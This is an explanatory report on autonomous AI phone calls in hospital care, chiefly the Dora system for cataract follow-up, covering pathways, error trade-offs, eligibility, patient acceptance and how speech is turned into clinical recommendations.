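# Autonomous AI Phone Calls in Hospital Care: Operating Procedures, Clinician Review and Escalation

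## What an autonomous phone-call system is and where it enters hospital care

An autonomous call is a telephone conversation with a patient that software conducts from start to finish, with no member of staff speaking. Hospitals use these calls for routine exchanges that would otherwise take up a nurse or doctor: asking someone on a waiting list whether they still want the operation, preparing them for it, checking on them afterwards. Much of the published evidence concerns one British product, Dora, which the Oxford company Ufonia makes, and most of that evidence is about a single job, the check-up after cataract surgery. (A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens; the surgeon replaces the lens with an artificial one.)

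A typical call is planned for about three weeks after cataract surgery. A synthetic voice greets the patient, confirms their identity and asks about five symptoms: redness, pain, worsening vision, flashing lights, and floaters, the specks that drift across the field of view. If the patient reports a symptom, the voice may ask further questions. *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (de Pennington, Mole and colleagues, 2021), the plan for a trial of Dora, gives the example of redness: a fading patch in the corner of the eye comes from the anaesthetic injection, whereas redness that has spread may mean infection. In the trial itself, calls took place an average of 29 days after surgery and lasted an average of 7 minutes 25 seconds, according to *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert, Milne-Ives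 and colleagues, 2024). After the call, the software compiles a report with a recommendation for the eye clinic. Clinicians review the report and decide what happens next, according to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026). All three papers have co-authors employed by Ufonia.

Each call has one of three outcomes. It is cleared if the software finds no reason for a clinician to contact the patient, and flagged if the software recommends that a clinician look at the case. Sevgi and colleagues call these outcomes "Pass" and "Fail". A call is incomplete if nobody answered, it cut off, or it did not gather all the required answers.

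### What does not count

In an autonomous call, software holds a conversation with the patient in which what the patient says affects what comes next, and no staff member speaks on the call. Most related technologies don't meet both conditions.

A recorded reminder ("your appointment is on Tuesday") plays the same message whatever the patient says. Push-button menus, which engineers call interactive voice response, respond only to a key press or a simple spoken choice from a script. Sevgi and colleagues place menus and conversational systems on one continuum, which seems right, so the border between them is a bit fuzzy. A reasonable test for a conversational system is whether patients can answer in their own words and get a sensible next question. Software that works through a fixed list of symptoms passes that test, but it is closer to a menu than the phrase "natural conversation" suggests.

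Text chatbots can do much the same clinical work. *PostOPbot* presents a chatbot that automates follow-up after tooth extraction. With a phone call, the patient needs no app, no training and no ability to read a screen, which matters when many of the patients are old and have just had eye surgery. But the software must first turn speech into text, and handle accents, hearing trouble and bad lines.

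Note-taking software is easier to rule out because the clinician still does all the talking. Computer Weekly's *Oracle readies AI note-taker for NHS* describes a product that drafts notes from the consultation for the clinician to review and approve. Software that assists a nurse during a phone call is also outside the definition, because the nurse still holds the conversation. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a trial of follow-up calls after patients leave hospital, suggests that software could prompt nurses during the call and summarise patients' concerns.

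Supervised calls are harder to classify. In the trial that Meinert and colleagues report, an ophthalmologist (a specialist eye doctor) listened to every call live and could take over. The calls were autonomous only while the ophthalmologist stayed silent, because "autonomous" means that the system does the talking, regardless of who listens or checks the result.

### The pathway, and why hospitals want to automate parts of it

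A pathway is the planned sequence of steps a patient follows for one condition or operation. For a cataract, an optometrist or family doctor refers the patient to the hospital, and the patient joins a waiting list. Staff check that the patient is fit and prepared for surgery, and the surgeon operates. Someone then checks the recovery, and the hospital either discharges the patient or puts them on the list for surgery on the other eye.

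Software can phone the patient at several of these points:

- On the waiting list, a call can establish whether the patient still wants treatment or has already had it elsewhere. NHS England's *Using Artificial Intelligence enabled technology to telephone patients* gives this as one hospital trust's reason for wanting its list checked. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals.)
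- Before surgery, Dora gathers the patient's history, explains the choice of lens and gives instructions for preparation, according to AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026), a conference page about Ufonia.
- After surgery comes the symptom check described above.

A patient may get more than one of these calls. The BBC's *AI assistant eases NHS pressure in cataract care* includes an interview with a 73-year-old man whom Dora phoned before his operation, to check that he felt well and wanted to go ahead, and again afterwards.

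The case for automating follow-up after cataract surgery is that there is a lot of it and most of it finds no problems. de Pennington and colleagues put the number of NHS cataract operations at about 450,000 a year, and cite Ufonia's review of 300 follow-up calls by expert clinicians, in which only 30 patients needed a face-to-face appointment. The review is company data, but researchers outside the company start from the same premise. *Remote follow-up after cataract surgery (CORE-RCT)* (Claessens, Wanten and colleagues, 2023), a trial plan from Dutch, Austrian and British eye hospitals, notes that most visits after cataract surgery are uneventful but still use staff time and hospital resources.

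How much staff time the calls free is uncertain. One of the trial's lead investigators told the BBC that Dora had made more than 12,000 calls in a year, each lasting about eight minutes, and compared this to two nurses calling all day. Those calls total about 1,600 hours, which is closer to the annual hours of one full-time nurse than two, although a nurse would also spend time redialling and writing up the calls.

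The saving also depends on what the hospital did before. In the trial reported by Meinert and colleagues, patients at Imperial College Healthcare in London normally returned for a face-to-face check at four weeks. Oxford normally discharged uncomplicated patients on the day of surgery and told them to see a high-street optometrist after six weeks. The call therefore replaces a hospital visit in London but adds a contact in Oxford. It might make care safer in Oxford, but it can save little clinic time there, so the paper's cost comparison uses only the London pathway. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a narrative review, describes AI follow-up as one component of a pathway and cautions that the evidence does not establish that it can replace conventional visits everywhere.

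### Conversing, recommending, acting

A hospital can hand over conversing, recommending and acting separately, though people who call a system "autonomous" often don't distinguish between them. Conversing means phoning the patient, asking the questions and collecting the answers. Recommending means turning those answers into an outcome, either cleared or flagged. Acting means that the hospital's computer changes something for the patient without a person deciding it, such as by closing the follow-up, booking an appointment or taking a name off the waiting list.

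A hospital could use an AI system only to talk to patients, and have a nurse read every transcript and make the judgement. It could also use a system to make recommendations without talking to patients. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* concerns software of this second kind, which assesses clinical outcomes from follow-up interviews in a completed trial. Dora, as Sevgi and colleagues describe it, talks to patients and makes recommendations, and the clinicians act. A system can therefore conduct whole conversations on its own without deciding what happens to a patient.

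In practice, whether the software only recommends or also acts depends less on the software than on what staff do with its reports. Meinert and colleagues analyse the cleared patients as people who, in ordinary use, would go home without further assessment by a clinician. If a clinic works this way and nobody opens the reports on cleared patients, the software's recommendation becomes the decision, without any change to the product. No clinician then checks the patients whom the software may have wrongly cleared.

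*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to divide work between staff and software. With a "human in the loop", a staff member reviews the software's output and decides whether and how to use it. With a "human on the loop", the software acts first and staff check afterwards. In an "automated" arrangement, the software does the initial work at scale and passes on the cases that meet preset criteria. The paper gives patient-facing conversation as an example of on-the-loop work, because staff cannot feasibly approve each sentence before the patient hears it. But a single phone call can fall into two of these categories at once, because its words reach the patient unreviewed while its recommendation may wait for a clinician. Asking whether the whole system has a human in the loop is therefore too coarse.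 The paper also rejects the idea that these arrangements form a progression, and notes that a human in the loop may remain the right long-term choice for many uses.

### Two ways to be wrong

Software that recommends an outcome can be wrong in two directions. Identifying the wrong recommendations requires a reference standard, the judgement or examination against which each outcome is scored. In the Dora trial, the reference standard was the decision of the ophthalmologist listening to the call.

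Here, "positive" means flagged by the software. A false positive is a flagged patient who does not need a clinician, and a false negative is a patient the software clears who does need one. The following invented example has 200 completed calls, with one patient in ten needing a clinician.

| | Needs a clinician | Needs no clinician | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 18 (true positives, TP) | 27 (false positives, FP) | 45 |
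| Cleared | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 153 (true negatives, TN) | 155 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who need a clinician whom the software flags:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{18}{18 + 2} = 90\%$$

Specificity is the share of patients who need no clinician whom the software clears:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP} = \frac{153}{153 + 27} = 85\%$$

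The two false negatives in this example are the patients who may come to harm. They have a problem, perhaps an early infection, but finish the call believing that all is well, so they may also put off ringing the clinic. The 27 false positives mostly take up staff time, since someone has to call each patient back, and they cause the patients some worry. Designers usually accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives, and Meinert and colleagues say that Dora's decision algorithm is designed to favour this trade-off.

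Because few patients need a clinician, specificity and overall accuracy can be misleading. Specificity in the table is 85%, yet 27 of the 45 flags are false alarms. Overall accuracy is a worse guide. The software gets 171 of 200 patients right (85.5%), but a program that cleared everybody would get 180 right (90%) and miss every patient who needed help. The table leaves out incomplete calls, so a hospital has to count them separately.

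### Rule-based and language-model systems

Two kinds of software can hold the conversation. In rule-based dialogue, people write every sentence in advance, and the patient's answer determines which one comes next. A large language model (LLM), trained on large amounts of text, composes its own replies, so it can deal with a question nobody foresaw, but nobody has checked its exact words beforehand. Sevgi and colleagues report that Dora's English-language NHS calls use a rule-based engine, and that an LLM will handle the conversation in a forthcoming ten-language trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In both versions, a fixed algorithm makes the recommendation and always gives the same result for the same answers. AI Engineer describes Dora more loosely, as a combination of LLMs and deterministic controls, so it helps to check which version a claim about Dora concerns.

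### How widely hospitals use these calls

By late 2026 autonomous clinical calls were in regular use but still uncommon. Ufonia's own count, relayed by AI Engineer, was more than 165,000 patient interactions across more than 22 NHS organisations in April 2026. In June 2025 *Ufonia*, a profile by SBRI Healthcare, which funds innovation for the NHS, reported over 75,000 consultations in 16 trusts. If "interactions" and "consultations" mean the same thing, which is uncertain, Dora handled roughly 9,000 calls a month between those dates across all its pathways. Dora's first trial call in the United States was only in late 2025. In Spain the company Tucuvi makes LOLA, which both phones patients and takes calls from them, according to its project page on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. *Tucuvi Raises $20M Series A*, a page by the investor Cathay Innovation, reports that several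 health systems use LOLA.

Much larger call volumes have been reported, but mostly for non-clinical calls. SoundHound AI's *MUSC Health expands use of SoundHound’s AI agent platform* (2026) reports more than 2.2 million patient calls at one South Carolina health system since 2024, for appointments and other non-clinical tasks. Pennic's *Vocca Raises $20M for Specialty-Specific AI Phone Agents* (2026) reports over a million calls a month for a company that answers the phone for medical practices. Catholic Health on Long Island first used voice software to help patients with forgotten passwords and usernames, according to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times*. A mistake in such a call is usually a nuisance, and the volumes are poor evidence about clinical calls, such as those that ask a patient whether an eye hurts. In July 2026, Sevgi and colleagues still described the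 market for clinical calls as nascent, with only a small number of providers.

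## Which conversations and which patients hospitals hand over

The conversations that hospitals hand over differ widely in how much harm a mistake could do. A wrongly booked appointment wastes a clinic slot, but if the software misses an infection after eye surgery, the patient can lose sight in that eye. Mistakes in booking and reminders do the least harm, followed by those in waiting-list checks, referral intake, questions before surgery, and follow-up after surgery or discharge. This ranking is rough, because a patient can mention something alarming on any call. Hospitals also don't adopt these calls in that order. The Royal Devon trust, for instance, started with questions before surgery and added reminders later.

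Cataract care covers most of this range within one pathway. *Automated clinical conversations across the cataract pathway* (2023) is a plan for evaluating Dora at hospitals in South East England, and the three people who conceived and drafted it worked for Ufonia. It sets out four calls, which run as follows from the cheapest mistake to the most expensive:

| Call | When | What the hospital receives |
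| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome questionnaire | 8 to 12 weeks after surgery | Answers to Cat-PROM5, a five-question patient questionnaire for cataract surgery |
| Reminder | In the week before surgery | Whether the patient intends to come, plus the same five answers |
| Pre-assessment | After referral, before the patient joins the surgical list | Symptoms, wish for surgery, medical risk factors, likely ability to tolerate surgery under local anaesthetic |
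| Post-operative check | 3 to 4 weeks after surgery | Significant symptoms, unanswered questions, and a recommendation: second-eye surgery, further review or discharge |

The planners expected about 8,400 patients in a year across at least seven centres, with up to four calls per patient. Each hospital could choose which of the calls to use.

### Booking and reminders

Patients make most booking calls. In November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced phone agents that could book an appointment, take a prescription refill request and answer a question about parking in a single call (Kayser, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, 2026). AWS says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers who are frustrated, raise an urgent concern or ask for a person.

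Hospitals were already using the software, but for narrower tasks. Temple Health in Philadelphia had used it since June to check callers' identities on thousands of calls a week, and planned to add prescriptions and password resets later. At UC San Diego Health, it had cut about a minute from calls that averaged four minutes. AWS put the saving at roughly 630 staff hours a week, which at a minute per call implies nearly 38,000 calls. Staff presumably handled the rest of each call, so these calls were not fully autonomous.

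Catholic Health on Long Island lets software complete some calls without staff. Its help desk for the online patient portal received about 5,000 calls a month, and the software handled 54% of them on its own on the first day and 64% later, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Catholic Health then extended the software to its patient-access lines, which take about 600,000 calls a year, starting with identity checks, triage and routing. These figures come from a conference session that Catholic Health held jointly with Notable, the software's supplier. Of the three tasks, triage needs the closest attention, because sorting callers by need can become a clinical task when someone reports a symptom such as chest pain.

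Royal Devon University Healthcare's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) records the trust's decision to extend its Dora pilot from pre-operative questions to reminder calls and outcome questionnaires. The trust wanted to reduce late cancellations and the administrative time spent confirming operations and collecting questionnaires. The software asks a preset list of questions and logs the answers. In the long run, the trust wants the results to go straight into Epic, its electronic record system, where clinical or administrative staff can see them.

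In a pilot at Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, 81% of patients completed the reminder call, and on-the-day cancellations fell from four a month to one in six months, according to DigitalHealth.London's *Implementing Automated AI-driven Dora Phone Calls to Patients*. The surgeon who led the pilot supplied the account, Ufonia is an alumnus of DigitalHealth.London's accelerator programme, and the pilot had no comparison group. Still, a fall of that size is hard to attribute to chance alone, and a call asking patients whether they will attend is a plausible cause.

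### Waiting-list checks

In March 2022 University Hospitals of Leicester had 453 patients waiting for spinal surgery and 3,588 waiting for orthopaedic surgery. Dora phoned adults who had waited more than a year. It asked about their condition and any new risk factors, whether they still wanted treatment and whether they had already had it elsewhere. It also told them the current waiting times. NHS England gives these results:

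| | Spinal | Orthopaedic | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients contacted | 211 | 1,805 | 2,016 |
| Calls completed | 161 (76%) | 1,170 (65%) | 1,331 (66%) |
| Wished to stay on the list | 141 | 1,057 | 1,198 |
| Possibly removable | 20 (12%) | 113 (10%) | 133 (10%) |

The counts in the last row come from subtraction because NHS England gives only the 12% and 10% figures, which are shares of completed calls. The 133 patients make up less than 7% of everyone contacted.

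NHS England also gives a second total: 2,249 patients contacted over four months, of whom 11% could come off the list. That is 233 more patients than the two groups combined, and NHS England does not explain the difference. Eleven percent of 2,249 is about 247 patients, nearly twice the 133 in the detailed figures. But 11% is also the midpoint of 12% and 10%, which is weak evidence that it, too, describes completed calls. The smaller count is the safer basis for a hospital estimating its own benefit.

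A waiting-list call is partly clinical, because it asks about the patient's condition. A spinal patient who mentions new weakness in the legs needs a clinician soon, whether or not they want to stay on the list. The calls also depend on the hospital's records, and the Leicester trust concluded that it still needed to check these regularly for patients who had died and for wrong phone numbers.

### When a patient says they no longer want surgery

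When a patient tells the software that they no longer want an operation, somebody ought to confirm this before the hospital takes them off the list. The published accounts don't establish who does. NHS England writes that such patients "could potentially be removed" but doesn't name who decides. An assistant service manager at Chelsea and Westminster told DigitalHealth.London that when patients state they do not want surgery, the clinic can give their appointments to others. She didn't say whether anyone phones the patient first.

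A patient recorded as saying "no" to surgery may only have meant that they couldn't make a particular date. Others may be frightened, or have given up after a year of waiting, and would change their mind if someone explained the operation. The software may also record the answer wrongly. In a Dutch study of Dora, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), two patients reported new floaters, but the software failed to capture their answers and asked again, and both then said they had none. The same could happen when the software asks patients about giving up surgery.

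The Leicester patients gave three kinds of reason, and each needs a different check. If a patient has had the surgery elsewhere, a clerk can confirm it from the records. If a major illness seems to rule surgery out, a clinician has to judge whether it does or whether the operation should only be postponed. If the patient has changed their mind, a member of staff should phone, ask why, and make sure the patient understands they are giving up their place.

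These checks would take little staff time. At ten minutes each, calling back all 133 Leicester patients would take about 22 hours, and the 1,198 who wanted to stay would not need a call. Wrongly removing a patient also does much more harm than wrongly keeping one. If someone who wants to leave stays on the list, the hospital has to make another phone call or, at worst, has an empty slot. A patient who wants surgery but is removed loses a place they have waited more than a year for, and may not find out for months. So the software can reasonably keep patients on the list by itself, but it should not be able to remove them by itself.

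Two English hospitals, Oxford and Buckinghamshire, already apply a similar rule when they add patients to a list. When a patient asks for surgery on the second eye during the Dora call, a clinician checks the medical record and lists the patient only if surgery seems appropriate (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant*). Hospitals could use the same rule for removals.

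### Referral intake

Software has an earlier and somewhat larger role in referral intake. Buckinghamshire, Oxfordshire and Berkshire West ICB's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template*, signed in April 2024, describes such a service for eye patients. An integrated care board (ICB) plans and pays for NHS care in its area. The board expected the service to handle about 6,000 patients in the initial period and about 15,000 a year after that.

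An optometrist or family doctor sends a referral to a single point of access run by Ufonia's staff. They fill in missing details from national records and load the referral into Dora. The software then phones the patient, confirms that the referral has arrived and explains the next steps. It asks about symptoms and medical conditions to check that the patient suits the pathway. It also offers a choice of NHS trusts and private clinics, using the patient's postcode to work out the distance to each. The chosen provider receives the original referral and a report of the call.

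A mistake here can send a patient to the wrong place or delay their care. The board rated delay from missing or wrong data as "possible" but the harm as "minimal". That seems right for a missing phone number but optimistic for a patient whose failing sight has a more urgent cause than a cataract, though a data-protection form isn't designed to analyse clinical harm. The board did not tick the form's box for automated decisions about people's access to a service, so it evidently did not think the software made such decisions. The receiving provider still does its own triage, using the answers from the call.

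### Questions before surgery

A pre-operative call collects information that affects the operation. If a patient doesn't mention a medicine or that they can't lie still, the surgeon may not find out until the day of surgery. The main protection is the appointment that follows, when a nurse can ask again and correct the record. According to Newcastle University (2024), the answers go into the electronic medical record before this face-to-face assessment, which then takes less time. If a hospital dropped the appointment for patients who gave reassuring answers, the same call would be much riskier.

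Chelsea and Westminster had a strong reason to want these calls. Every patient had to attend a pre-operative clinic in person, but 30% to 50% didn't turn up, and only about 70% of those who came agreed to surgery. With Dora, 65% of patients completed the pre-operative call. A nurse at the hospital told DigitalHealth.London that clinics now ran on time because the screening answers arrived beforehand. The hospital made just over a thousand Dora calls of all kinds in six months, and the software cleared 63% of the completed ones.

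### Follow-up after surgery or discharge

A hospital can reach nearly every patient with follow-up calls and still learn little about their recovery. In April and May 2019, the orthopaedic department of Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing used automated calls to follow up 270 patients after surgery. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients* (Bian, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) compared them with 2,656 patients whom staff had phoned over the previous year. The software reached 92% of its patients and staff reached 93% of theirs. In both groups, about 93% of those reached gave a full set of answers.

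The system was supposed to cover wound healing, exercises and complications, but the answers were mostly about satisfaction. In the sample call that Bian and colleagues print, the software asks for three ratings (of the ward, the health advice and the nursing), then for complaints and any other questions. About 11% of the 28 comments that patients made to the software concerned medical matters, compared with 87% of the 68 comments that staff wrote down. Part of the gap arose because nurses tended to record only what they could not answer on the spot. Bian and colleagues also suspect that patients talked more freely to a person. Software has changed a great deal since 2019, but a hospital can still mistake a completed call for a completed check-up.

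On the post-operative call, Dora asks patients directly about their symptoms. Patients can also ask questions, such as when they may drive, swim or stop their eye drops, according to de Pennington and colleagues. If Dora cannot answer, it flags the case. *Investigating the Impact of Automation on the Health Care Workforce* describes how the clinic needs no new computer system, because staff add patients to a call list and get back a report in a fixed format. Dora cannot discharge anyone. At Oxford and Buckinghamshire, a clinician reads the summary and discharges the patient, lists them for surgery on the second eye or arranges a call back.

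Higham and colleagues, several of whom work for Ufonia, followed every patient listed for this call during the first seven months at each of the two hospitals, in 2022 and 2023. Clinicians listed 1,636 patients, of whom 1,580 were eligible. Of these, 1,358 answered the phone and 1,213 completed the call. (The abstract gives 1,269 completed calls, but 1,213 fits the paper's other percentages.) The software cleared 767 patients, which is 63% of completed calls but only 47% of listed patients. A manager planning staff time needs the lower figure, because staff still have work to do for the other 53%, even if they only read the notes of a patient who didn't answer.

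Other hospitals have published less detail. Frimley Health reported that more than 2,100 follow-up calls since December 2022 had freed 530 nursing hours, or about 15 minutes a call, which is believable if it includes dialling and writing up the call. Milton Keynes University Hospital started a 12-month trial on 29 July 2024, according to Digital Health's *Milton Keynes University Hospital trials Dora AI assistant*. That year the BBC counted nine hospital trusts using Dora, mainly in the south of England.

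The riskiest calls of this kind go to people who are ill at home. Barts Health in London runs a pilot called Ovia, in which software phones patients at agreed times and asks for readings such as blood pressure, pulse and oxygen level. More than 30 patients with lung conditions use the service. Clinicians see the answers immediately, and the respiratory team gets an automatic alert if a patient's oxygen level drops. The conversation is simpler than a cataract check, but an error could be far more dangerous, because no alert would go out if the software recorded an oxygen level of 85 as 95.

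### Patients who cannot use the calls

Dora is intended for adults who could manage the same phone call in English with a health professional. For follow-up after cataract surgery, the operation must also have been uncomplicated. Hospitals exclude anyone with an urgent problem or serious difficulty communicating. About 80% of cataract patients qualify, according to an estimate made from earlier experience when the South East England evaluation was planned.

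The 97% eligibility at Oxford and Buckinghamshire covers only patients whom clinicians had already selected. At Oxford, for example, clinicians ticked a box on the surgical form if they thought the call would suit the patient. The other 3% turned out to have had complex surgery, or to have trouble with English, hearing or cognition. One in five is therefore the safer estimate for a hospital working out how many patients will need another route.

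Patients with complicated eyes would need closer follow-up anyway, so excluding them from the calls does them no harm. But deaf patients, patients with dementia and patients who speak little English may have eyes suitable for a routine check, and are excluded only because the check is done by phone. They may also find it harder than others to ring the clinic when something goes wrong, so it matters what the clinic offers them instead.

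Hospitals say little about what excluded patients get instead of the call. In Leicester, patients who could not take a call because of deafness, cognitive impairment or language got the trust's usual letter confirming their appointment date and time. The letter leaves out the call's questions about whether the patient still wants surgery or has got worse, and it may be no use to someone who cannot read English. At Oxford and Buckinghamshire, patients already under the eye clinic for another disease, such as glaucoma, stayed with their usual clinic. A fair replacement for patients who cannot take the call would let them answer the same questions in a form they can use, such as an interpreted call or a face-to-face appointment.

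Partial difficulties are harder to screen for than complete ones. The *Cataract Literature Report* (2025) from LOCSU, a support body for local optometrists' committees, warns that people with hearing impairments or neurodiverse conditions may find Dora difficult. Many of them would be considered eligible. In the Buckinghamshire, Oxfordshire and Berkshire West service, information about deafness, cognitive impairment or language comes with the referral, so it is available only if the optometrist or doctor noticed the difficulty and recorded it.

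Higham and colleagues tested whether the calls worked less well for some groups. They found no significant difference in call status by age, gender or ethnicity, or between first and second eyes. The result on age is reassuring because the median age was 77 and the oldest patient was 99. The result on ethnicity is weak because only 71 of the 1,636 patients were Asian and 37 were Black, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Most patients who could not hold a conversation in English had also dropped out beforehand. Higham and colleagues conclude that Dora "does not exacerbate digital inequalities", but their data support this mainly for older people who speak English.

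Whether phone calls include or exclude patients, though, depends on what the hospital offered before. Barts Health chose its pilot patients because they had struggled with the smartphone app that its home-monitoring service otherwise relies on. One of them said she much preferred talking on the phone.

### Calls in other languages

About 5.1 million people in the United Kingdom, close to 8% of the population, have a main language other than English, according to Sevgi and colleagues. The ten-language trial planned at Moorfields Eye Hospital covers languages including Polish, Bengali and Spanish, according to the hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*. The trial had not begun as of July 2026.

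To prepare the Turkish version, Sevgi and colleagues held a two-hour focus group in May 2025 with seven Turkish-speaking adults recruited through a community charity. All seven said their English was limited. They first talked about their experience of eye care in Britain, then heard a recorded call in which Dora spoke Turkish with a volunteer. They learned only afterwards that the caller was software.

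Much of their interest in the software came from problems with the alternatives. They described interpreters who arrived late, behaved confrontationally or ended calls abruptly, and some felt that interpreters left out clinical details. Many relied on their adult children to translate, which caused friction and left little privacy. Software that spoke Turkish would let them discuss their health without a relative or an interpreter listening. This privacy, a benefit English speakers would hardly think of, may be the best argument for the multilingual version.

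The group accepted the software only for routine matters and wanted a clinician for anything complex or emotionally sensitive. The researchers turned the group's wishes into a 10-point checklist for a good call: preparation, verification, confidentiality, clarity and pace, voice, empathy, interactivity, dialect handling, accessibility, and efficiency. The hospital should tell patients to expect the call (preparation), and the caller should prove it is genuine (verification). The group found the recording a little fast and wanted the software to speak slowly in standard Istanbul Turkish but also understand regional dialects. They also wanted to be able to ask more than one question.

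The checklist is a good set of design requirements, but it is weak evidence that people would accept the calls. None of the seven people in the group took a call, and all of them already had links to a charity that could help them. Sevgi and colleagues present the checklist as a starting point and plan to test it with speakers of other languages.

### What patients think of the calls

Most studies of Dora measure acceptance with the Net Promoter Score (NPS), which comes from market research. At the end of the call, the software asks how likely the patient is, on a scale of 1 to 10, to recommend it to a friend or colleague. The score subtracts the unhappy from the enthusiastic and ignores everyone who answers 7 or 8:

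$$\text{NPS} = \%\,(9\text{ or }10) - \%\,(1\text{ to }6)$$

In the Dutch study, 31 of 96 patients answered 9 or 10 a week after surgery, and 18 answered 6 or less. That gives 32.3% minus 18.8%, or +13.5. The results so far are:

| Study | Mean answer (1 to 10) | NPS | Usability (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier UK studies, as Wanten and colleagues summarise them | 8.55 and 8.59 | +45 to +51 | 3.96 |
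| Higham and colleagues, Oxford and Buckinghamshire | not given | +47 | not measured |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 1 | 7.59 | +13.5 | 3.19, measured once |
| Wanten and colleagues, week 4 | 7.38 | +12.6 | |

The British scores are good, but they leave out the people most likely to dislike the calls. Only patients who reach the end of the call are asked for a rating. At Oxford and Buckinghamshire, 367 of the 1,580 eligible patients didn't answer or didn't finish, so any who hung up in irritation couldn't give a low rating. Patients also give their rating directly to the software, which may make some of them more polite.

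The usability score in the Dutch study comes from a separate questionnaire that 98 patients completed after their last visit. They gave high marks for audibility (3.97), ease of use (3.94) and simplicity (3.89). Their lowest reported mark, 2.46, was for whether the call was equivalent to seeing a clinician in person.

Wanten and colleagues, some of whom work for Ufonia, offer three explanations for the gap between Dutch and British scores. The Dutch version relied on more limited language-processing resources, which may have weakened its speech and speech recognition and made the conversation less fluent. Dutch patients may value personal contact more. Every Dutch patient also had the normal phone call or hospital visit, so they could compare the software with a clinician directly. The study cannot separate these explanations, but the last is the most interesting for hospitals. If it is right,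 the British scores partly reflect patients who had nothing to compare the call with.

The Dutch patients were also volunteers. Of 168 suitable patients, 57 did not consent. Some of those who declined expected the call to be difficult, and others strongly opposed digital health care in general. A hospital that makes Dora its standard follow-up will also phone patients like these.

In the British trial that Meinert and colleagues reported, the researchers surveyed only 20 patients about acceptability, as LOCSU notes. Most were content, but Oxford University Hospitals reports that some worried about the lack of a "human element" in cases with complications. The Turkish-speaking group raised a similar concern a year later.

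All these studies surveyed patients after one or two calls. An older American study, *Automated Remote Monitoring of Depression* (2016), followed low-income patients with diabetes who received repeated automated calls to check for depression. The share who reported a high willingness to use the calls fell from 90% at six months to 64% at twelve months and 60% at eighteen. More patients also came to find the calls intrusive. The technology was much cruder than today's, and a cataract patient will get four calls at most, so the drop may not matter much for eye clinics. It matters more for a service like Ovia, which calls the same patients repeatedly, because a patient who stops answering may have falling oxygen levels.

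## How the software turns a patient's answers into an outcome

When a patient tells Dora that their eye has gone red again, the software converts the speech to text, matches the text to a predefined meaning, labels the symptom, and then combines the labels for all five symptoms into a recommendation. Each step uses only the previous step's result, so an early mistake can affect the outcome. The table shows how one invented answer, with an invented score and threshold, would go through the steps that Wanten and colleagues describe for the Dutch version.

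| Step | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Speech to text | "yes it's gone a bit red again since the weekend" |
| Matching to a meaning | "Red eye", confidence score 0.91 |
| Comparison with the threshold | 0.91 is above 0.70, so the software does not repeat the question |
| Label, after any follow-up questions | Redness: present, clinically significant |
| Outcome | Flagged |

### Speech to text

Ufonia buys in the first step, which is transcribing the patient's speech. In 2023, Dora streamed the patient's voice to a combination of commercial transcription services, which returned text during the call, according to *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023), a paper with three Ufonia employees among its six authors. Another commercial service turned Dora's replies into speech. An update to one of the transcription services could therefore change what Dora picks up, even if Ufonia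 changes nothing.

Engineers usually grade transcription by its word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the patient actually said. The formula counts every word equally, which makes it a poor fit for medicine. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, a WER of 20%, and the meaning is reversed. In an invented example, a patient says "oh yes it's been fine thank you" and the software transcribes it as "yes been fine thanks". That is four errors in seven words, a WER of 57%, but the errors are harmless.

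To test how well WER tracks clinical harm, Ellis and colleagues (six of the ten work for Ufonia) collected 298 patient utterances that software had transcribed with errors. Of these, 123 came from 21 live Dora calls and the rest from mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians compared each transcript with the correct version and judged whether the errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most errors would not have, in their view. WER tracked the clinicians' judgements poorly. More elaborate measures also did poorly, although those designed to compare meaning did somewhat better.

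The sample left out every utterance that the software transcribed perfectly and deliberately included some that it transcribed badly, so it can't show how often dangerous errors occur in ordinary calls. It does show that a low word error rate is weak evidence of safety. A hospital would learn more by asking how often the software turns a "yes" into a "no".

Ellis and colleagues also set up a large language model to grade the errors, and it agreed with the clinicians' final labels in 45 of 50 test cases. The model needs a correct transcript for comparison, so it is useful for testing a transcription service but can't catch mistakes during a live call, when nobody has a correct transcript yet.

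### Matching the text to an intent

Patients describe a red eye in many ways, such as "bloodshot", "a bit pink" or "like I've been swimming". A classifier, which is a model trained on example sentences, sorts each answer into one of a fixed set of meanings called intents, such as "red eye" or "poor vision". Ufonia's developers and clinicians drew up Dora's intents using two earlier studies and experience from real calls.

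The classifier also gives each match a confidence score. If the score falls below a preset threshold, Dora asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, and allows up to two attempts. Once the software has identified the patient's intent, fixed rules select the next question so that the call covers every symptom in a sensible order.

The current system is only partly rule-based. People wrote the questions and the rules, but a trained model classifies the meaning of the patient's answers, and it can misclassify a phrase unlike any in its training examples.

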